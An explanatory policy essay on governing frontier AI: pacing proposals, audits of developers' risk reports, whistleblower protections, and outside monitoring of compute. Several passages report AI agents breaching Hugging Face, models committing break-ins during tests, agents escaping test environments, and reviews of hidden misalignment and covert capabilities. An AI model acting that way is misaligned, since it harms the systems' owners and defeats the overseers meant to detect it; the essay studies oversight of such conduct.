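Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the government to go beyond collecting information. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he argued that developers must improve their models more slowly because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and because the Hugging Face breach had shown what a misaligned group of agents could do. He called for outside evaluators inside each company and coordination among democratic countries, followed by an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He did not call for a halt to training, but thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

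White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him, though Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction more than the details. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. VandeHei and Allen observed that eleven weeks after the essay there were still no new laws or real enforcement.

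*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally, which would close much of the gap in today's rules. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) adds that the wait would apply only to a model significantly more capable than those before it.

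Anthropic has adopted a shorter version, in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security work during that time. It also delayed the main training of its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, took the difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 as a sign of the commercial pressure on Anthropic. Amodei replies that the wait may get longer, and that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

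How much would a wait slow things down? Less than its length suggests, because research continues with the older model. If the new model would make research *g* times faster than the old one, a wait of *w* days costs:

$$w\left(1 - \frac{1}{g}\right)$$

If a new model speeds up research by 30%, waiting 14 days to use it sets the company back about three days, and waiting 90 days sets it back about three weeks. If the model doubles the speed, the delays are seven days and 45 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off, and finds 14 days absurdly short. Six such waits add up to 84 days, but with a 30% speed-up each time, they would delay the sixth model by less than three weeks.

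Anthropic's 14-day wait is therefore a very weak way to slow development. The better argument for a wait is that it gives people time to examine a model before it is used to develop its successor. Fourteen days is short even for that, since the EU Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, with a model before release. A wait of 60 to 90 days would comfortably allow for that.

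A legal wait would be hard to enforce without the internal reports described above, because a regulator would need to know when each model finished training and what the company used it for afterwards. Developers could also avoid the wait by dividing one big improvement into several smaller ones, none of which makes a model "significantly more capable". The exception for safety work is necessary to avoid delaying security repairs, but some safety research, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, also makes the model a better product.

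### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council and was Trump's AI czar, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry's leading firms shape for their own benefit. He argued that big companies can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses are now building.

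Sacks is right that fixed costs favour large firms. A permanent team of outside evaluators would burden a company with 50 employees much more than it would Anthropic. Companies that ask for regulation also have a chance to write it around their own practices, and Anthropic already follows much of what Amodei recommends. If Congress set a fixed compute threshold, cheaper chips would bring more companies under the rules each year.

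But his objection about small custom models doesn't fit this proposal well. Parekh describes the proposal as applying only to companies at or near the frontier, so a business that adapts a modest model for its own use would not need to wait or hire evaluators. Reporting alone also takes little work. The Commerce Department estimated that its 2024 proposal would have taken each of 15 companies about two months of one person's work a year.

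*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as also saying that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect a company from liability. A company trying to capture its regulator would probably want the opposite on both points, so his positions make the charge less convincing, though they don't prove that his motives are pure.

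Whether the speed limit would protect the leading companies depends on what a new model must be "significantly more capable" than. If the comparison is with the best model anywhere, only the leader has to wait, and its competitors get time to catch up. If it is with the company's own last model, every company has to wait, including a newcomer that is far behind, and the leaders keep their advantage longer. Anthropic's voluntary rule is closer to the first version, because it covers models that advance the frontier. Congress should probably choose that version too, which would answer much of Sacks's complaint about the speed limit, though not his complaint about the cost of audits.

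In September, Sacks said that companies were free to slow down voluntarily and that product liability, rather than an approval system, should discipline AI (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability gives a company a reason to be careful without requiring officials to understand its research. It works best when a customer buys a product, suffers harm and knows whom to sue. A model that stays inside the company has no customers, and the people it harms may not be able to tell whose it is. Hugging Face caught the intruders itself but did not know whose agents they were until OpenAI got in touch.

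## Who checks that what developers report is true?

A regulator that receives a developer's internal figures still has to decide whether to believe them. The developer usually writes the report, chooses the tests and holds the only copy of the logs. Government testers can try a model themselves, but they learn little about how the developer uses it or whether staff follow the company's rules. Outside auditors can look into both, and employees may already know that a report is wrong.

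### What an audit can check

People use the word "audit" for three jobs that need very different access:

| Job | Example of a question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with a safety framework | Did the company run the promised tests before its staff began using the model? | The framework, dated internal records, staff interviews |
| Accuracy of a claim | Do the logs support a report of "three incidents"? | Unredacted reports, raw data, freedom to choose what to look at |
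| The risk itself | Could the model cause a catastrophe despite the safeguards? | Internal models, with and without safeguards, plus training details, monitoring records and plenty of time |

Anyone can check a little of a developer's compliance from published documents. If a developer promises a test in its framework and leaves it out of the system card, a reader can ask why. But only someone with access to internal records or the people who ran the test can establish whether it took place before or after staff started using the model.

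METR has done the most public work on the other two jobs. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and its summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the survey was weak evidence, because the sample was small and people answer such questions badly. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence that had emerged since, including METR's own tests. A simple pass or fail would not have shown the flaws in Anthropic's evidence or why METR accepted the conclusion anyway.

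Testing a model from outside has limits too. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, using the kind of remote access that a customer has. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to be more confident.

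Some facts can be found only in a developer's logs. In July, Anthropic searched its test runs and found three break-ins by its models, but the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for an outside review by METR, and it contained a fourth break-in, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Preparing for the review therefore exposed an incident that the company had overlooked for seven months.

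Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the company found no further cases as serious as the first four. A search of this size is difficult to check. A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 working years. Random sampling wouldn't help much either. If each break-in filled one transcript, an auditor who read a million at random would have less than a 1% chance of seeing any of the four. The auditor needs the full logs and its own way of searching them, preferably one that doesn't rely on the model under investigation.

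### METR's October 2026 review

On 20 October METR published its opinion of Anthropic's main claim about misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). Anthropic claimed that the risk of misalignment leading to a catastrophe was low as of 15 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) explains that Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" in February and raised the rating because of the break-ins. The claim covered Model 2, an unreleased system that was more capable than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic's staff used heavily.

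Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do serious harm without getting caught. Several concern the models' aims, including one that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely. Others concern safeguards, such as monitoring that would probably limit the harm if a model misbehaved. In principle, the argument has some redundancy, because good safeguards could contain a model with bad aims.

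Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". METR had more information a year earlier for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), because Anthropic gave it internal materials, written answers and staff interviews. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October 2025 review but did neither, and METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions.

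METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put much less weight on the safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic included in the internal version but withheld from the public led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

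This reason for reassurance weakens with each more capable model. Anthropic had already launched Claude Opus 5.5 four weeks before METR published its opinion of the July models.

METR also was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose that *p* is the probability, before the review, that the risk is high, and *m* is the chance that the review misses a high risk. If the review never raises a false alarm, the probability that the risk is high after a reassuring result is:

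$$\frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)}$$

If *p* is 10%, a review that misses a high risk one time in ten reduces the probability to about 1%, while one that misses it half the time reduces it only to about 5%. Nobody knows *m* for METR's review, but it could be large because METR had access to only one document. METR could not search the logs for incidents that Anthropic had missed, question the staff who ran the monitoring or test Model 2 for hidden aims.

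The veto is also a problem, even though Anthropic did not use it, because when a company can block reviews, readers see only the ones it allowed. The harsh language in this review suggests that Anthropic tolerates criticism, but outsiders cannot know how many other reviews were never published.

### What deeper access added

Five days before METR published the review, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to employees'. The two assessments METR published on 5 November show how much such access can add.

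In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which was the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found a central estimate just below two in the private version. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

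The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close the company was to its threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Readers of the public report could not have discovered this, but METR had both versions and permission to compare them in public.

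The new terms also let METR disclose when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. This is an improvement. However, Anthropic heavily redacted what METR wrote about the pace of research, so the public can see that evidence is missing but cannot judge it.

Ajeya Cotra thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature. An accountant compares a company's books with standards that took decades to develop. But she argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI has no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify. She wants the evidence published so that researchers can argue about it and develop standards. Anthropic replies, in effect, that some of the evidence would help attackers or competitors.

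Her criticism applies mostly to audits of the risk itself. An auditor can already check whether a company counted its survey answers correctly, ran a test on the promised date or reported every break-in. But an auditor can offer only an informed second opinion on whether a model is safe, and a government would be wrong to treat that opinion as a certificate.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

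Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, citing problems with METR's independence, staffing and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. The objection about authority is stronger, because Anthropic can end METR's access. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but banks cannot remove those supervisors.

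METR's public criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that the auditor is independent of the companies it evaluates. METR has said that Anthropic miscounted a survey, that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that the company may have crossed a threshold it said it had not reached. METR also says it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free access to their models.

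Commercial auditors have a more ordinary conflict of interest. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. One of its other evaluators is the consultancy Accenture, and in December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to bring Claude to corporate customers. An Accenture team that found a serious fault in Claude would be criticising a product its colleagues sell.

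The best experimental evidence on this problem comes from factories in India. Gujarat required certain polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year, and each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things at once:

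- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent staff repeated a random sample of the pollution readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Many false readings were just below the legal limit, so the errors were probably deliberate. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the plants' emissions varied), with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. This average effect is modest, but it came from changing the auditors' incentives without changing the pollution limits.

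Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so worse auditors are unlikely to explain the less honest reports under the old system. However, the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

AI auditors have the same incentive, since one who upsets a client may lose the next contract. But the trial depended on being able to find out the truth. A second team can measure emissions from the same chimney, and the law sets a limit on them. Nobody can measure the probability that a model has hidden aims, so a government cannot pay auditors for estimating it correctly. Random assignment would also be harder, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and very few teams qualified to examine them. The factories also had a regulator that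 could punish them, while many AI audits involve no regulator.

The lesson therefore applies best to factual claims. A public body could choose the auditor, charge every developer a fee and pay the auditor from those fees. A second team could recount a sample of the incidents or rerun some of the tests. These measures would make a regulator more likely to get accurate facts, but it would still have to decide what they mean.

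Financial auditing offers a weaker remedy that is easier to adopt. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 let companies keep paying their auditors, but it barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the same clients and created a public board to inspect their work. An equivalent rule for AI might bar Accenture, but not METR, from auditing Anthropic.

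### Audits required by law

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year. Its successor, SB 53, has no such requirement. In the Carnegie Endowment's report, Ziosi and others describe SB 53's approach as "trust but verify" and conclude that California still needs to strengthen the verification.

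Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, which gives auditors time to recruit staff and agree on methods. But if AI's cyber capabilities kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate UK AISI estimated in February, they would grow more than tenfold between the signing and the first audits.

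A company's rules for approving internal use probably change slowly enough to be audited once a year. But a developer could train a model, use it for research and replace it between two annual audits, so checks on individual models need to happen when the company starts using them.

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have the state attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. (The federal FRONTIER Act also includes licensed private verifiers.) Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer could use it as a defence if somebody sued over harm from its model. This would give companies a reason to seek scrutiny, and certifiers could update their standards faster than a legislature could. But developers might choose the easiest certifier, much as Gujarat's factories could choose a friendly auditor, and still gain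 a defence against people their models had harmed. The attorney general could withdraw approval from a lax certifier, but only after discovering the problem.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405 the same year. In its original form, the bill would require AI auditors to enrol on a public state register and let people report auditors' misconduct. This would help the public find out who audits AI and help catch the worst offenders. It would do less about the ordinary pressure on honest auditors to keep clients happy, because companies would still choose and pay their auditors.

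### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. Its four points, as summarised by Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cover:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment
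2. oversight staff with enough power to stop models hacking into systems
3. assessment by independent outsiders
4. an independent board committee that reviews the company's progress on its controls.

The accord had no dates. After a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the White House published some on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

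| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls and try to convene the independent board committee |

The case for the accord is that it is already in place, while Congress is at an impasse, the president opposes federal AI legislation, and Illinois's audits are more than a year away. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves important questions open. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a start. If all six companies meet the first deadline, outside auditing will have gone from an experiment at a few companies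 to normal practice in about three months.

But a company can meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract. Stan points out that the auditor has no date to finish by. The deadline also does not specify what the auditor should examine. Each company picks its own auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Four weeks is a short time to find one of the few qualified teams, so some companies may hire a large consultancy they already work with.

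President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the companies announced no way to enforce it. A public promise can still have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for deceiving consumers. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, not the commission. California's SB 53 may offer a better route, because a large developer that writes the auditing promise into its published safety framework would risk a fine for breaking it. Whether companies do this by January would be a good test of how serious they are.

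### Whistleblowers

An employee who helped to run a test, or watched a manager cancel it, already knows where an auditor would need to look. Employees can also report between audits and cost the state almost nothing, but they risk their careers, and in AI they may also risk shares worth millions of dollars.

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then released former staff from these agreements. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

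SB 53 partly addresses that complaint by protecting some reports of danger even when nobody has broken a law. The table compares it with the EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and with a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025.

| | California: SB 53 | EU: whistleblower directive | US: AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
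|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and contractors |
| For reporting what | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Violations of federal law, serious dangers the company has not dealt with, and security lapses |
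| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company who can act on the report | The company, national authorities or the EU AI Office, and in some cases the public | Federal officials, Congress or the company |

Large developers in California must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and tell them every month what they have done about the report. The employees who are covered also have strong protection against retaliation. If one of them sues and shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

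Too few people have whistleblower protection under California's SB 53. An engineer who maintains the data centre might discover that somebody had switched off the monitoring of an internal model, but would not clearly qualify, because safety is not part of the engineer's job. California's general labour law protects all employees who report suspected violations of the law, but not those who report dangers that are legal. SB 53 also does not protect someone who goes straight to a newspaper.

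The thin record so far suggests that knowledge inside companies often does not reach the authorities in time. On the day of the White House accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face breach. According to Duball, the newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. SB 53's protections had been in force since January, so any of those employees who worked on safety and believed the danger was catastrophic could have told the attorney general. Nobody has said publicly that any of them did, and the state's first anonymised summary of whistleblower reports is not due until 2027.

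An employee may also have trouble knowing whether a danger is serious enough to qualify. For example, a poorly isolated hacking test can look like an ordinary security problem until the AI agents escape the test environment. The law requires only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, but an engineer without a lawyer may be reluctant to report it without knowing how a court would interpret that phrase.

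SB 53's whistleblower protections also do not cover outside auditors. METR's team can see much of what Anthropic's own risk staff see, but they are not Anthropic employees, so the law does not stop the company from ending their access if they take a concern to the attorney general. The EU's whistleblower directive already covers contractors, and California could protect outside auditors with a short amendment. It should do so before companies hire many more of them.

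## What can be monitored without the developer's help?

Outsiders can photograph data centres from orbit and estimate how many chips a manufacturer has sold without a developer's permission, whereas auditors need access that the developer can withdraw. These methods measure AI hardware fairly well but reveal much less about what the hardware is doing.

### Satellites, permits and sales figures

Epoch AI, a research group, keeps an open database of large AI data centres. Its staff learn of sites from news, company announcements or social media, then buy satellite photographs and search local records. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Permits often add detail. Diesel generators normally need an air-quality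 permit, and the application may show how many buildings the company plans.

Chips turn their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment gives a rough idea of how much power a site can use. Epoch counts the cooling units and their fans, looks up what similar products can handle, and calculates:

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

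IT power is the electricity available to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, the model's estimate of cooling capacity almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. In other cases where Epoch had a reference figure, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of it. Epoch thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

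Mistaking the type of cooling can cause bigger errors. Epoch first estimated a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because it had misidentified the cooling equipment. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans to count. The method estimates how much power a site could use, which may be well above what it uses on a given day.

Epoch estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a rival model from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells its results to companies. Governments have better satellites and can demand records from electricity suppliers, but they rarely publish what they find. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* offers only the hope that Washington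 secretly keeps a credible estimate of China's capacity.

Chip sales provide a partial check. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates Huawei's shipments of Ascend AI chips at 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, about 1.3 million in total. Epoch estimates about 1.5 million by the end of March 2026, which is compatible because it includes another quarter. However, sales data usually record only the first buyer, so they miss smuggling.

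All these counts go out of date quickly. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a list that was complete today would miss half of the world's capacity in seven months. Growth may be slowing, because *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

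Anyone with an account can also test a public model, and companies, universities and government institutes all do. The results depend heavily on the quality of the test. Epoch AI (2025) examined OSWorld, a benchmark of how well models operate a computer, and found that its tasks were simple and that success often depended on interpreting ambiguous instructions. Outsiders cannot test a model the public cannot use, so nobody outside OpenAI could have tested the model that wrote its 722 mathematics manuscripts.

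### How much computation could a site have done?

Suppose that an observer has worked out that a data centre holds 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that speed (its utilisation), the time needed to reach California's compute threshold is:

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{5} \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} = 2.5 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 29\ \text{days}$$

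The table shows how many days it would take if the chip count, the utilisation or both were 50% lower or 50% higher.

| | 20% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 60% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 chips | 116 | 58 | 39 |
| 100,000 chips | 58 | 29 | 19 |
| 150,000 chips | 39 | 19 | 13 |

The slowest case takes nine times as long as the fastest, so a site that ran for 30 days could have done anything from 2.6 × 10^25 to 2.3 × 10^26 operations. That whole range is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but California's threshold falls within it. An outsider could therefore be fairly confident that a single training run of this kind fell under the EU's rules, but could not tell whether it fell under California's.

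The top speed is uncertain too. The 10^15 figure is for an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. The chip is nearly twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers, which Epoch believes most frontier training now uses. Using 8-bit numbers would cut the 29 days to about 15 at the same utilisation.

Better photographs can improve the chip count, but they do not help much with utilisation.

Even an exact total would not show what developers had trained at the site. The same 10^26 operations could produce one very large model or ten smaller ones, or be used for failed experiments or answering customers' questions. Epoch often cannot tell which company is using a site, because developers rent capacity from firms such as Oracle and Amazon under secret contracts. The estimate is best treated as an upper limit on what someone could have trained there.

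### Horinger and Colossus 2

Outside monitoring is most useful where the observer has no legal right to ask questions. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye, in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026), compared Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia with Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX and is the world's largest AI data centre. They worked out Horinger's capacity as follows:

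1. They excluded the northern part of the campus, which had too few cooling towers for modern AI servers.
2. They estimated from the cooling equipment that the other four finished buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers.
3. They looked for signs of activity. Water vapour hung above one building, and some cooling fans had coloured "ghosts" in the photographs, which meant that they were turning.
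4. They concluded that three buildings were running, and used Huawei's past sales to infer which chips were inside, allowing four months between sale and use.

That gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C does about 76% as much work as an H100, so Cottier and Bye converted the total into 81,000 "H100-equivalents". Horinger therefore has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

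The 90% confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. If the figure for Colossus 2 were exact, Horinger would have between 3% and 12% of its computing power, so Horinger seems to be much smaller, though the exact share is uncertain. The inference about the chips is the weakest step, since no photograph shows what is in the racks. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also relies on a report that about 76% of the racks in the area are occupied. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

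Horinger has only a small fraction of Colossus 2's computing power, but it could probably train a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations within three months if Huawei devoted the whole site to it. With the assumptions used above, 81,000 H100s would reach that threshold in about 36 days (20 to 80 days across the confidence interval).

### Who is renting the chips?

Chinese companies also use a great deal of computing power outside China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that the South China Morning Post put their remote access to foreign data centres at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and expected it to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure equals about 12 Horingers. Satellites can photograph all of these data centres, but the images don't show who the customers are. The cloud companies bill those customers and so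 have records of them.

"Know your customer" proposals would require cloud companies to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power, as banks must identify people who open accounts. US export law did little to encourage this, because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A company that could not buy a restricted chip could therefore rent one in a third country.

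The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, narrows that gap. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre known to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. Data centres and chip exporters must check who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. A data centre that was already serving such customers has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Shopping sites and social networks can still rent chips for their recommendation systems.

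According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Those chips would need about ten years to reach 10^26 operations at the speed assumed above. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting a contract. To stay under the limit, a customer that wanted 100,000 H100s would have to spread them over more than 130 unconnected sites, and would struggle to train one model on them.

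The rule is strict, but it checks nationality and was not meant to alert officials when an American developer starts a huge training run in Texas. A broader version could make cloud companies report any customer that uses enough computing to train a frontier model. Cloud companies already know who pays and how many chips they use, and could report both without opening customers' files. That seems a sufficient answer to the objection that businesses would have to show confidential work to their cloud company, and perhaps to a government, if the rule is limited to a few very large customers. It would be much less convincing if officials also wanted to know what each customer was training.

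### Where are the chips?

Customer checks fail if the chips are not where the seller thinks they are. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China. If each chip cost around $30,000, that would be more than 80,000 chips, enough to rival Horinger.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make exporters verify where advanced chips end up. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements from the company, and location signals as the possible methods. Signals are the toughest option. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply that only it could have signed. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply takes *t* milliseconds,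 the distance *d* in kilometres satisfies:

$$d \leq \frac{200 \times t}{2}$$

A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow network can make a chip look further away than it is, but a smuggler cannot make a distant chip look close, because its reply would have to travel faster than light does in the cable. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, notes that developers have demonstrated this kind of check on H100s.

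The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him the company could meet them, though never in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The basic technique works on existing chips, so the practical doubts are more about cost and tampering than about whether it is possible.

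Critics object that foreign customers will buy from someone else if American chips report their location. Supporters think the checks would increase sales. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that officials could approve more exports if they could tell where the chips went, and that the signals can protect customers' privacy from government surveillance. The privacy claim is reasonable, since a time delay contains no information about the customer's work, although buyers would have to trust that the mechanism does nothing else. It is less certain that exports would become easier. Supporters often say Malaysia and Indonesia would benefit, but the November rule added licence requirements for both, with an exception for American-owned companies.

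The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By 9 December negotiators had added it to the annual defence bill, which still needed final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Location checks are close to becoming law, but exporters don't have to carry them out yet.

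The details of these requirements could make them weak. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version let the Commerce Department choose the method, so it could require only "periodic" audits. A smuggler who knew the date of an audit could bring the chips back for the day. The same version gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement. At its recent growth rate, the world's computing capacity would more than triple in a year.

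### What outsiders will still miss

Counting chips works best when training a dangerous model takes an enormous data centre, and works less well as training needs fewer chips. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, a developer that needs 100,000 chips today will need 25,000 of the same chips in two years. Location checks on American exports also miss hardware made elsewhere, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips are beginning to power training runs.

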